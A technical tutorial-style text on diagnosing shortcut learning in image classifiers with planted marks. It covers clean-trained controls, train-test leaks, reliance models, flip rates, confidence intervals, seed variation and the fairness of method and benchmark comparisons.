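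Rotation is the simplest rule for more than two classes. Xiao and colleagues made a test set in which each class has backgrounds from the next class in the list. But this tests each class with only one wrong cue, which depends on the order of the list. Planted marks are easy to vary, so it is usually better to spread all the wrong marks evenly over the images of every class. With ten classes and 1,000 test images in each, every combination of class and wrong mark would get about 111 images. The experimenter can then report an average and see which pairs of classes are most affected. For the decorrelated copy, the marks are drawn from all ten, including the correct one, so a network that always follows the mark would be right on a tenth of the images.

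### The clean-trained control

A network may do worse on the adversarial copy because it learned the shortcut or because the mark hides part of the image it uses to classify. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in detectors of fake speech, where changing a suspicious part of the sound can also mask legitimate evidence. The clean-trained control separates the two explanations, because the mark can still lower its accuracy by hiding image content even though the control can't have learned the shortcut.

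The comparison needs two networks and at least two test sets. Dagaev and colleagues give all four accuracies for the coloured digits.

| Training images | Coloured test digits | Ordinary test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 0.969 | 0.996 |
| Coloured digits | 0.999 | 0.384 |

Colour lowered the control's accuracy by only 0.027, so the coloured digits were still easy to read by shape. The other network's accuracy fell by 0.615 when the colour was missing. Hardly any of that drop can be due to the difficulty of the ordinary digits, since the control got 99.6% of them right.

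The same comparison gave a very different result for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Dagaev and colleagues redrew each photograph in an artistic style unique to its class.

| Training images | Stylised test photographs | Ordinary test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.022 | 0.414 |
| Stylised photographs | 0.880 | 0.005 |

The control scored 0.414 on ordinary photographs but only 0.022 on stylised ones, so the styles had removed most of what it used to recognise the objects. The network trained on stylised photographs fell from 0.880 on stylised photographs to 0.005, or chance, on ordinary ones, but it may have had little usable content to learn from. Without the control, this fall would look like an even purer case of shortcut learning than the digits. The main text of the paper quotes 0.880 for stylised photographs and 0.414 for ordinary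 ones, but these scores come from two different networks. Every row of such a table has to come from the same trained network.

The control matters most when the experimenter compares a marked copy with an unmarked one. Two-sided marks of equal size and opacity damage the shortcut and adversarial copies about equally, so most of the damage cancels when those two are compared, but not when the clean and adversarial copies are. A one-sided mark damages the positive images in one copy and the negative images in the other, so even the comparison of shortcut and adversarial copies needs a control. The control for the X-ray letters barely changed across the copies, and the same was true in *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026), a study of audio watermarks.

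The control should have the same architecture, training images, initial weights and training length as the marked network, with α = 0 as the only change. However, the control has never seen marks, while a network trained with them may have learned to ignore the damage they do, so subtracting the control's loss could correct too much. A network trained with uninformative marks (q = 0.5 in the two-class sweep) is a useful second reference. Xiao and colleagues trained a similar network on objects with random backgrounds. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 percentage points across five test sets with the same objects and different backgrounds. When the backgrounds came from the next class, it was 22.3 points more accurate than the ordinary network, although it did worse on the original photographs.

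### Leaks between training and testing

All copies of an image must stay on the same side of the train-test split. If the experimenter adds watermarks before splitting the files, a marked copy may end up in the training set and the unmarked copy in the test set. Medical datasets need to be split by patient. Many examinations in MIMIC-CXR-JPG include several images, so a random split by image would often put two views of the same chest on opposite sides.

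Public benchmarks may already contain such leaks. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched the CIFAR-10 training set for duplicates of the 10,000 test pictures and found 286, mostly the same photograph with different colours, scale or position. A ResNet-110 had an error rate of 0% on the test pictures with duplicates in the training set and 5.3% on the whole test set.

A network that has memorized a picture may label it correctly despite a wrong mark, so test pictures duplicated in the training set can hide reliance on the shortcut. The effect is small for CIFAR-10, where the duplicates could raise the network's score to only about 3% even if it got every other adversarial picture wrong. The effect could be larger for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where Barz and Denzler found that 891 test pictures had duplicates in the training set. They replaced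 the duplicates in both test sets and published the new versions as ciFAIR.

Reusing test images for further training can cause a much larger leak. Schnake and colleagues held back about 500 digits for testing and made two test sets from them, one with the mark on every 6 and the decorrelated set. They removed the mark from the first set as well as they could, fine-tuned their networks on it, and scored them on the second. If the two sets contain the same digits, which their description suggests but they do not state, the networks were scored on digits they had already trained on. That would raise all the final accuracies, though it would affect the removal methods similarly.

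Information about an adversarial test set can also leak into a model through the developer's decisions. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020) examined VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures. Its designers made the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing, and the two distributions were roughly inverse. For most published methods, developers used the test set to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Many of these methods did well by exploiting the inversion, for example by answering mostly "yes" where the usual training answer was "no". Teney and colleagues showed that very simple baselines, including one that drew its answers at random, could beat the best published methods on some types of question.

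A developer who keeps whichever version of a network scores best on the adversarial set may favour networks that treat the mark as evidence for the opposite class. Such a network still uses the mark, and it would fail on the shortcut set and do no better than chance on the decorrelated set.

It is safest to choose settings on validation images with the same pattern of marks as the training images, as Dagaev and colleagues did, and to score the adversarial set once at the end. This also matches the position of a real developer, who doesn't know about the shortcut. Some methods need tuning examples in which the association is broken, and those should come from separate images. To check whether such a method works on more than the mark it was tuned for, the developer can then plant a different mark, retrain with the same settings, and run a final test.

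## Reading the scores

Testing produces one score for each copy of the test images. Networks that work in different ways can get the same score on one copy, but their scores usually differ on another, so it is best to read them together.

### Common patterns

The table gives made-up accuracies for two equally common classes, each with its own mark. A network that has learned the core feature can classify 90% of clean images correctly.

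| Clean | Shortcut | Adversarial | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | The network ignores the mark or can't detect it |
| 90% | 97% | 75% | It combines the mark with the content |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | It learned the content but follows the mark alone when there is one |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | It never learned the core feature |
| 90% | 75% | 75% | The mark merely hides part of the content |
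| 90% | 75% | 97% | It treats the mark as evidence for the other class |

If the mark merely hides content, the control trained on clean images loses accuracy too. A clean score at chance level could mean that the network never learned the core feature, or that clean images differ so much from its training images that it can't use what it learned. Retraining only the output layer on decorrelated images helps tell these apart, because accuracy on new decorrelated images should recover if the rest of the network already responds to the content.

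Palepu and Beam's CNN, with AUCs of 0.872, 1.000 and 0.001, had learned the content but relied on the letters when they were present. Other results don't match the table as closely. In *Look at What Matters*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained networks to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 on photographs of the retina. They planted a mark whose presence depended on whether the disease was at least moderate. The mark was in a corner outside the retina in some experiments and at a fixed place inside it in others. They tested the networks on APTOS and DDR, two collections from sources not in the training data.

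Each score is a quadratic weighted kappa, averaged over three training runs. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the correct grades, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Large errors lower the score more than small ones.

| Network | Mark | Collection | Clean | Shortcut | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | outside the retina | APTOS | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.604 |
| Ordinary | outside the retina | DDR | 0.680 | 0.802 | 0.644 |
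| New method | outside the retina | APTOS | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| New method | outside the retina | DDR | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| New method | inside the retina | APTOS | 0.855 | 0.835 | 0.573 |
| New method | inside the retina | DDR | 0.716 | 0.819 | 0.619 |

On APTOS, the ordinary network did slightly worse with a helpful mark than with none. The mark indicated only whether the grade was at least 2, so it may have led the network to give some images the wrong grade on the correct side of that cutoff. The clean score is therefore an uncertain baseline here. The drop in score from the shortcut copy to the adversarial copy is more consistent, at 0.192 on APTOS and 0.157 on DDR.

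Equal scores on all copies show that the mark doesn't affect the output, but not why. With the mark outside the retina, the new method's scores look like those of a network that ignores the mark. But the method first finds the retina and grades only that part of the picture. In testing, it kept the largest connected bright region, which left out the marked corner. When Zhang and colleagues counted every sufficiently bright area as retina, the same trained networks scored lower on the adversarial copies than on the shortcut copies, by 0.245 on APTOS and 0.333 on DDR. The networks had learned the mark in training, and only the outline of the retina had kept it from affecting the grades.

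### A simple model with two numbers

A rough model turns the shortcut and adversarial accuracies into an estimate of reliance. Suppose a network follows the mark on a share r of images and classifies the rest from their content, with accuracy a. In the shortcut copy, following the mark always gives the right answer, and in the adversarial copy it always gives a wrong one:

shortcut accuracy = r + (1 − r)a

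adversarial accuracy = (1 − r)a

The value r is a network's score on the shortcut copy minus its score on the adversarial copy. If a network scores 0.95 on the shortcut copy and 0.55 on the adversarial copy, then r = 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40, and a = 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) measures shortcut bias more simply, as the error rate on images where the two features conflict. For the same network, this rate is 0.45. The extra 0.05 comes from images that the network classified from their content and got wrong. It equals the error rate on the shortcut copy, so subtracting that rate gives 0.40 again.

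Psychologists have used the same algebra for decades. Larry Jacoby published the process dissociation procedure in 1991 to separate automatic from deliberate influences on memory (reviewed in Balota, 2026, *Attention, memory and consciousness*). The procedure compares a condition in which both influences lead to the same response with one in which they oppose each other.

Lindsay and Jacoby applied it to the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word and name the colour of its letters. When the word and the colour disagreed on most trials, the estimated influence of word reading was 0.30, compared with 0.56 when they mostly agreed. The estimate for colour naming hardly changed (0.88 and 0.84). Making the colours less clear affected only the estimate for colour naming. An experimenter can check the model for images in a similar way. A fainter mark should lower only r, and blurring the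 content should lower only a.

Critics of Jacoby's procedure mostly object to its assumption that the two influences are independent. As Balota recounts, Curran and Hintzman found correlations between the two estimates, and in one experiment longer study seemed to strengthen recollection but weaken familiarity. Jacoby replied that their instructions had changed how participants did the task. When he changed the instructions, he got results consistent with independence.

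The assumption is doubtful for image classifiers too, because a network probably doesn't classify a random subset of images by the mark. It may instead add the evidence from the mark and the content on every image, so the mark mainly decides the difficult ones. Suppose the content evidence is normally distributed and the mark shifts it by a fixed amount. Accuracy is then Φ(u) on clean images, Φ(u + v) on the shortcut copy and Φ(u − v) on the adversarial copy, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, u is the strength of the content evidence and v is the effect of the mark.

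Under the additive model, scores of 0.95 and 0.55 give u + v = 1.645 and u − v = 0.126, so u is 0.885 and the clean accuracy should be 81%. The model with r and a predicts 92% from the same scores, so the clean score can help decide between the two models if clean images are neutral. The gap of 0.40 is useful in both models, but under the additive model it is the net share of images for which the mark determines whether the answer is right.

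The model with r and a also fails in some simpler cases. If the mark hides content, a is lower on marked images than on clean ones. If the network treats the mark as evidence for the other class, r comes out negative, which is impossible for a share. The equations also don't apply to AUCs, which involve no decisions about single images.

### Reliance and over-reliance

A network can have a large r even if it learned well. If the mark predicted the label correctly more often than the content did in training, following the mark was the best policy for images of that kind. To measure over-reliance, the experimenter needs to know how much an ideal classifier trained on the same data would rely on the mark.

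Hermann and colleagues defined such a measure for their artificial data, which had one shortcut and one core feature. They tested each model on 900 combinations of the two features, spread evenly over the possible values, and calculated

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(c)| )

where n is the number of combinations, and s and c are the values of the shortcut and the core feature. The sign is +1 if a value points to the positive class and −1 if it points to the negative one. If ŷ is 1 for a positive answer and 0 for a negative one, reliance is 1 for a model that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. The shortcut bias is then

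shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

One of their trained networks had a shortcut bias of 0.53, so it used the shortcut much more than the data justified.

They made a similar comparison with photographs from Waterbirds. The type of bird matched the label in 99% of the training photographs, and they varied how often the background matched it. They then tested ResNet-18s on 1,000 congruent and 1,000 incongruent probes, which correspond to the shortcut and adversarial test sets.

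As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on the congruent probes and fell on the incongruent ones. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The same happened with celebrity photographs when the label was "attractive" and the other feature was a smile.

The comparison shows that predictivity alone can't explain how much the networks relied on the background. But the networks had only 1,200 training pictures, so part of their apparent over-reliance may have been a reasonable response to birds they couldn't yet recognise well. Hermann and colleagues attribute the excess to the background's greater availability, which is partly another way of saying that the birds were hard to recognise. Availability and predictivity may also be hard to separate in practice. In a later study, Lim and colleagues found that a shortcut's availability, by their own measure, was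 higher when the shortcut agreed with the label more often.

### An ideal classifier for the X-rays

A fairer benchmark would account for how much the network can learn from the image content. For the X-rays, the AUC of the CNN trained on clean images, 0.866, provides an estimate. An ideal classifier with the same content evidence would combine it with the evidence from the letter. Each letter was on 81% of positive training images and 9% of negative ones.

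1. Suppose the content evidence follows two normal distributions with the same spread, one for positive and one for negative images. If their means are d standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(d/√2). An AUC of 0.866 requires d/√2 = 1.108, so d = 1.567.
2. Express the evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the image is positive. In a random pair, the content of the positive image then gives it an average lead of d² = 2.454 over the negative image. The standard deviation of this lead is √2 × d = 2.215.
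3. The letter multiplies the odds by 0.81/0.09 = 9 when it is there and by 0.19/0.91 = 0.209 when it is not. In log-odds, it adds ln 9 = 2.197 when present and ln(0.19/0.91) = −1.566 when absent. The difference is 3.764.
4. In the shortcut copy, the positive image of every pair has the letter, so the average lead is 2.454 + 3.764 = 6.218. Dividing by 2.215 gives 2.807, and the AUC is Φ(2.807), or about 0.997.
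5. In the adversarial copy, the negative image has the letter, so the average lead is 2.454 − 3.764 = −1.310. Dividing by 2.215 gives −0.591, and the AUC is Φ(−0.591), or about 0.28.

An ideal classifier would therefore rank most pairs wrongly on the adversarial copy. Its gap between the two copies would be about 0.72. The CNN trained with letters has a gap of 0.999, which is about 0.28 larger.

The CNN's adversarial AUC of 0.001 also indicates how much weight it gave the letter. To produce that score with the same content evidence, the letter would have to change the log-odds by about 9.3 instead of 3.764. Adding the letter to an image would then multiply its odds by about 10,000, while the training rates justify a factor of 43.

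An ordinary test would hardly detect that the CNN gives the letter too much weight. On new images marked the same way as the training images, the ideal classifier would have an AUC of 0.953, and one that gave the letter as much weight as the CNN does would have an AUC of 0.950. The extra weight matters only for pairs of images in which the letter is wrong and the content is right, and such a test has few of those pairs.

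The benchmark depends heavily on the quality of the content evidence. With the same rates of marking, an ideal classifier would score as follows.

| AUC from content alone | Ideal shortcut AUC | Ideal adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.08 |
| 0.866 | 0.997 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.94 |

An adversarial AUC of 0.001 would be ideal for a network that could reach an AUC of only 0.70 from the content. When two networks have different clean scores, the one with the lower adversarial score may have relied more on the mark only because its content evidence was weaker.

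### How far to trust the benchmark

The 0.28 figure assumes normal distributions for convenience and uses 0.866, which is an average over five findings. Repeating the calculation for each finding gives ideal adversarial AUCs from 0.10 for atelectasis to 0.44 for edema, with an average of 0.30, so averaging makes little difference. The calculation also ignores errors in the training labels, which would justify somewhat more reliance on the letters.

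Its most serious simplification is considering only one letter, although under the real marking rule a lone A was a much more reliable sign of atelectasis than an A among other letters.

Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that 30% of patients with atelectasis have none of the other four findings, and 0.3% of patients without atelectasis have all four. A lone A would then appear on 0.81 × 30% = 24.3% of patients with atelectasis and 0.09 × 0.3% = 0.027% of the others, so it would multiply the odds of atelectasis by 900 instead of 9.

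Suppose also that 40% of patients without atelectasis have none of the five findings. About 10% of images with atelectasis and 42% of images without it would then have no letters, so the absence of letters would multiply the odds of atelectasis by about 0.24. The log-odds difference between a lone A and no letters grows from 3.764 to about 8.2, and the ideal adversarial AUC falls to about 0.004.

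That is close to the CNN's score. The CNN certainly relied on the letters, but much of the apparent over-reliance under the simple calculation could be a good response to the full marking rule. We can't tell how much without knowing how often each combination of findings occurs. If the experimenter instead decides separately whether each letter will be correct, the calculation for a single mark is much closer to the real training data.

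### When AUC and accuracy disagree

A mark can change a network's classifications without changing its AUC. Suppose a network gives every positive image a score of 0.8 and every negative image 0.2, and a mark raises the score by 0.4. In the adversarial copy, the unmarked positive images score 0.8 and the marked negative ones 0.6. Every positive image still scores higher than every negative one, so the AUC is still 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, the network classifies all the negative images as positive.

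Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, describe the same problem in toxic-comment detectors that give higher scores to comments mentioning certain groups of people. One of their measures is the AUC for toxic comments that don't mention a group and harmless comments that do. The adversarial copy for a one-sided mark has the same structure, with unmarked positive images and marked negative ones. Borkan and colleagues found that this AUC misses small shifts in the scores.

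They therefore added a measure that compares examples with the same label. For the positive class it is

½ − P(score without the feature > score with it)

where both scores belong to randomly chosen positive examples. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. With planted marks there is an even simpler check, because the experimenter can measure how much the score of each image changes when the mark is added.

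When one label is rare, accuracy can also stay the same while the AUC changes. A network that called all 234 X-rays negative for consolidation would be right on 201 of them (86%) regardless of which images had the letter, but its AUC could fall from 1 to 0.

An AUC near 0 on the adversarial copy is strong evidence that a network uses the mark, because something must be pulling it towards the wrong answer and the copies differ only in the mark.

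An adversarial AUC near 0.5 is ambiguous, because it can come from networks with quite different behaviour.

| Clean AUC | Shortcut AUC | Adversarial AUC | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The network uses neither content nor mark |
| 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The mark hides the content |
| 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.50 | The mark and the content are equally strong on average |

In the X-ray calculation, the letter and the content balance, giving an adversarial AUC of 0.5, when the letter changes the log-odds by 2.454, which multiplies the odds by about 12. The training rates justified a factor of 43, so a network with an AUC of 0.5 would have relied on the letter less than its training data justified. Its developer may want that, since the letter won't be reliable in use.

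### How often single images change answer

The flip rate is the share of test images for which the network's answer changes when only the mark changes. It needs no labels, so an experimenter can measure it on any collection of images by adding the mark to each one. *Belief-Sim* (2026) uses the same definition for text, where a shortcut is removed or altered, and also reports the average absolute change in the probability of the original answer. The spurious score, a related measure used for rare marks, counts rises in probability above a fixed threshold.

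Some researchers use "flip rate" for the net change in answers instead of the share that changed. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) defines it as a paired difference in proportions between runs with and without a cue. Suppose a mark moves 60 of 1,000 images into its class and 20 out of it. The share of changed answers is 8%, but the net difference is 4%. The net difference better measures how strongly the mark shifts answers toward its class, and the share of changed answers shows how unstable the answers are. A paper should state which one it reports.

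It is also necessary to state which two copies are being compared. For a two-class network that fits the model with r = 0.40 and a = 0.92, 40% of answers change between the shortcut and adversarial copies. Only about 37% change between the clean and adversarial copies, because some of the clean answers were already the wrong class that the adversarial mark indicates.

Any change to an image can change the answer in a close decision, so a flip rate above zero doesn't prove that the network learned a shortcut. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), the researchers changed a feature of X-rays that was correlated with fluid around the lungs in the training data. When the correlation was strongest, the rate of changed answers was 0.593 after ordinary training. Adding training images with the feature changed lowered it to 0.115, close to the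 rate with no correlation. For a planted mark, the corresponding baseline is the flip rate of the clean-trained control.

*UNMASK* (2026) uses a similar baseline for text classifiers. It takes examples in which a cue contradicts the correct label and checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's label more often than when the cue is absent. When a cue occurs naturally, the examples with and without it are usually different texts, so other differences between them could affect the comparison. With a planted watermark, both rates can be measured on the same images, with and without the mark.

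Flip rates and changes in probability can also lead to different conclusions. Zhang and colleagues added the mark inside the retina to clean photographs and measured the average change in the probability of at least moderate disease and the share of photographs whose predicted grade changed.

| Collection | Network | Change in probability | Grade changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | Ordinary | 0.211 | 23.5% |
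| APTOS | New method | 0.180 | 52.2% |
| DDR | Ordinary | 0.246 | 25.4% |
| DDR | New method | 0.115 | 48.2% |

The mark changed the new method's probability of at least moderate disease less than the ordinary network's, but it changed about twice as many of its grades. An answer can move from 2 to 3 without affecting that probability, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because on DDR the new method's probabilities for all five grades also changed less overall. Its two most probable grades may often have been close together, so a small shift was enough to change the answer. The change in probability is more relevant to a clinic that only refers patients with at least moderate disease, while the flip rate is more relevant to one that uses the exact grade.

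### An interval for 234 images

A score from a few hundred images is an estimate. Suppose a two-class network is tested on 234 images and gets 222 right on the shortcut copy (95%) and 129 right on the adversarial copy (55%). Because both copies contain the same images, the experimenter can count how many the network got right on both copies, only on the shortcut copy, only on the adversarial copy, or on neither.

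| | Right on the adversarial copy | Wrong on the adversarial copy |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the shortcut copy | 125 | 97 |
| Wrong on the shortcut copy | 4 | 8 |

Only the 97 + 4 = 101 images with different results contribute to the gap, which is (97 − 4)/234 = 39.7%. Its standard error is

√(97 + 4 − (97 − 4)²/234) / 234 = 0.034

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the gap is 33 to 46 percentage points. The flip rate is 101/234, or 43%.

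Pairing matters more when the gap is small. Suppose the clean-trained control gets 210 images right without the mark and 205 with it. If 7 images are right only without the mark and 2 only with it, the gap is 2.1 points with a margin of 2.5. Treating the copies as two unrelated sets of images would give a margin of 5.7. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 2 would happen 18% of the time, so there is no clear sign that the mark lowers accuracy. Even if the classifier's answer changed on none of the 234 images, the true flip rate could still be as high as 3/234, or 1.3%.

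The width of an AUC's confidence interval depends most on the number of images in the smaller class. Irvin and colleagues calculated their intervals with DeLong's method, which makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. A common approximation gives a margin of error of about 0.06 for the clean-trained CNN's AUC of 0.840 on cardiomegaly, which has 68 positive images, and about 0.07 for its AUC of 0.895 on consolidation, which has 33 positive images.

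All these formulas assume that the images are independent, but the 234 X-rays come from 200 patients. If 34 patients had two images each and both images always gave the same result, the intervals would be about 14% wider. One solution is to keep only frontal X-rays. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) did this with the same 234 images and 668 more, leaving 720 images from 700 patients.

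Another solution is to resample patients instead of images, as in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026). For the planted mark test, the computer would draw 200 patients at random, allowing repeats, take every copy of every image from each, and recalculate the gap. It would do this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results would form the interval. The same method works for differences between AUCs.

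### Several training runs

An interval over test images applies to one trained network. To draw conclusions about a training method, the experimenter also needs to know how much the result varies across random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training images.

Scores on ordinary test images can hide this variation. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six seeds of a speech recognition model. Their word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on another collection. The seed that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the other collection. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that changing only the seed of a language model can greatly change how strongly it learns spurious correlations.

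Some differences between seeds are noise from the test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), networks had an average accuracy of 94.42%, and the best seeds reached more than 95%. But after long training, the seeds that did well on one half of the test images had almost no advantage on the other half. An experimenter can check the gap between the shortcut and adversarial copies the same way. If the seeds with large gaps on one half of the images also have large gaps on the other half, the networks differ in how much they rely on the shortcut.

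Three runs give only a very rough idea of how much results vary. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a penalty for always responding to the same place in the image reduced reliance on the mark inside the retina. On DDR, the fall between the shortcut and adversarial copies was 0.329 without the penalty and 0.199 with it, an improvement of 0.130. The standard deviation over the three runs without the penalty was 0.120, and the interval for the improvement extends about 0.29 to each side, so the penalty may have had no effect.

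Even a precise average can be misleading if the runs fall into separate groups. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained networks to decide whether two shapes were the same and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of image. In its two best configurations, most of the five runs did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did much worse on all of them, even though the runs differed only in the order of the training images. If half the runs in a planted mark experiment ignore the mark and half follow it, an average gap of 50 points describes none of the networks, so a paper should report every run's scores.

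## Using the test to judge training and explanation methods

Researchers use planted marks mainly to find out which training method produces the network that relies least on the mark, and which explanation method can distinguish a network that relies on the mark from one that doesn't. Either kind of method can do well because of a detail of the experiment that won't be present in practice.

### Penalising attention to the background

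Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, compared eight network designs with their method, ISNet. For one task, distinguishing three dog breeds, they added a triangle to the background of the pug images, a circle for Tibetan mastiffs and a square for Pekingese. Their "biased", "standard" and "deceiving" test sets correspond to the shortcut, clean and adversarial sets.

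ISNet uses heatmaps during training. It computes them with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from one of the network's outputs and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (wⱼₖaⱼ / zₖ) Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activity of input j, wⱼₖ is its weight in unit k, and zₖ is the sum of all contributions to that unit. If two inputs contribute 8 and 2 to a unit, they receive 80% and 20% of its relevance. ISNet adds a small constant to zₖ, which makes the maps less noisy.

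The method also needs a mask for each training image that shows which pixels belong to the dog. It penalises relevance outside the mask:

loss = (1 − P) × classification loss + P × heatmap loss

A larger P makes the network more resistant to the background. The penalty has to cover the heatmaps of all the classes. If it covered only the map for "pug", the network could still use the triangle to lower its outputs for the other two breeds, and "pug" would have the highest output. After training, the network doesn't need masks or heatmaps.

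The scores in the table are F1 scores averaged over the three breeds. For one class, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of images the network correctly assigned to the class, FP is the number it wrongly assigned to the class, and FN is the number of images of the class that it missed.

| Method | Trained with masks | Shortcut | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | no | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
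| ISNet | yes | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| Cut out the dog, then classify | yes | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 |
| RRR (penalises background gradients) | yes | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 |
| GAIN (trains on Grad-CAM heatmaps) | yes | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| Vision transformer | no | 0.637 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| Ordinary network, clean-trained | no | – | 0.556 | – |

The ordinary network classified 192 of the 201 test images correctly with helpful shapes, 89 without shapes and 10 with misleading ones. The paper's text gives the network's clean score as 0.546, but 89 correct answers (44%) is closer to the 0.419 in the results table.

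ISNet scored about 0.55 on all three sets, almost the same as an ordinary network trained without shapes. A developer who tested only on images like the training images would have rejected ISNet, because an ordinary network trained with the shapes scored 0.926 on those images. ISNet's lead over cutting out the dog is too small to treat as a real difference, since the standard deviation from the test images alone is about 0.035.

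In another task, the networks classified COVID-19 and other pneumonias on chest X-rays, again with added shapes. ISNet scored 0.775 on all three test sets, while an ordinary network trained without shapes scored 0.546. The ordinary network wasn't free of shortcuts, because the training images for different classes came from different hospitals. A clean-trained control shows what a network does without the planted mark, but a training method can still outperform it.

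### Winning through the setup

The shapes were always in the background, which ISNet's masks identified. The experiment therefore shows that ISNet can ignore a region that someone has labelled irrelevant, but not that it can recognise a shortcut. The penalty would not apply to a letter stamped over the lungs.

The most informative comparison is with the other methods that used masks, RRR and GAIN, which still relied heavily on the shapes. The comparison with the vision transformer, which had no masks, is less fair. A method can also outperform others by cropping out the mark, as in Zhang and colleagues' eye-disease experiment.

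Random changes to the training images can have a similar effect. Bassi and colleagues rotated and shifted the X-rays, which can push a shape out of the picture, but left the dog pictures unchanged to keep the shapes in place. If one method in a comparison uses heavy random cropping and another doesn't, the first may perform better simply because its network was trained on fewer marks.

Other methods rely on the shortcut being easier to learn than the content. For example, the two-network method of Dagaev and colleagues gives less weight to training images that a tiny network already classifies confidently. This suits a simple shortcut, such as a coloured line in a corner. But if the core feature is simple and the shortcut is complicated, the method will give less weight to the images that best show the core feature.

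A fair comparison therefore needs some extra conditions.

1. Give all methods the same information, or report those that use masks or labels for the mark separately.
2. Use the same network design, the same random changes to the images and the same number of tuning runs for every method.
3. Plant a second mark on top of the content, where neither a mask nor a crop can remove it.
4. Add a task in which the usual roles are reversed, so that a small, simple sign near the border is the core feature. A method that always ignores borders or simple features will do badly on it.

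### What makes a benchmark able to rank methods

Even a fair comparison may give a ranking that holds only for one mark and one task. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published scores for 22 training methods on several benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds, the bird pictures with land and water backgrounds, but the second worst on NICO++, a set of objects photographed in different settings. Across all the methods, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

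The scores were worst-group accuracies, meaning the network's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A group is a combination of label and shortcut feature, such as waterbirds on land. The average score was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but the methods' scores were spread about equally widely on both, so the disagreement can't be explained by scores bunching near the top of one scale.

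Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a useful benchmark.

1. Ordinary training must fail, which means that its accuracy must differ widely between groups. Otherwise there is nothing for a better method to repair.
2. Different methods must get different worst-group scores.
3. The benchmark must rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The third criterion requires a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much of their difficulty comes from the shortcut. This depends on how often the shortcut feature coincides with the label, how easily the network can learn that feature, and how easily it can learn the core feature. The correlation alone is not enough, because a network that sees only shades of grey can't use a digit's colour, however well the colour predicts the label.

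They therefore train the same kind of network twice. The first network has ordinary training (M_ERM). For the second (M_RW), each image has a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, which makes the shortcut less useful. The difficulty statistic K compares the two networks on the worst test group:

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

X stands for the images in that group and Y for their correct labels. If the reweighted network gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.6 and the ordinary one gives it 0.2, the log ratio for that image is ln 3, or about 1.1. A high K means the shortcut causes much of the difficulty, and a K near zero means reweighting hardly helps.

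K changed as intended when Bell and colleagues altered the benchmarks. It rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
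| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals and plants from two continents | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-9, original backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

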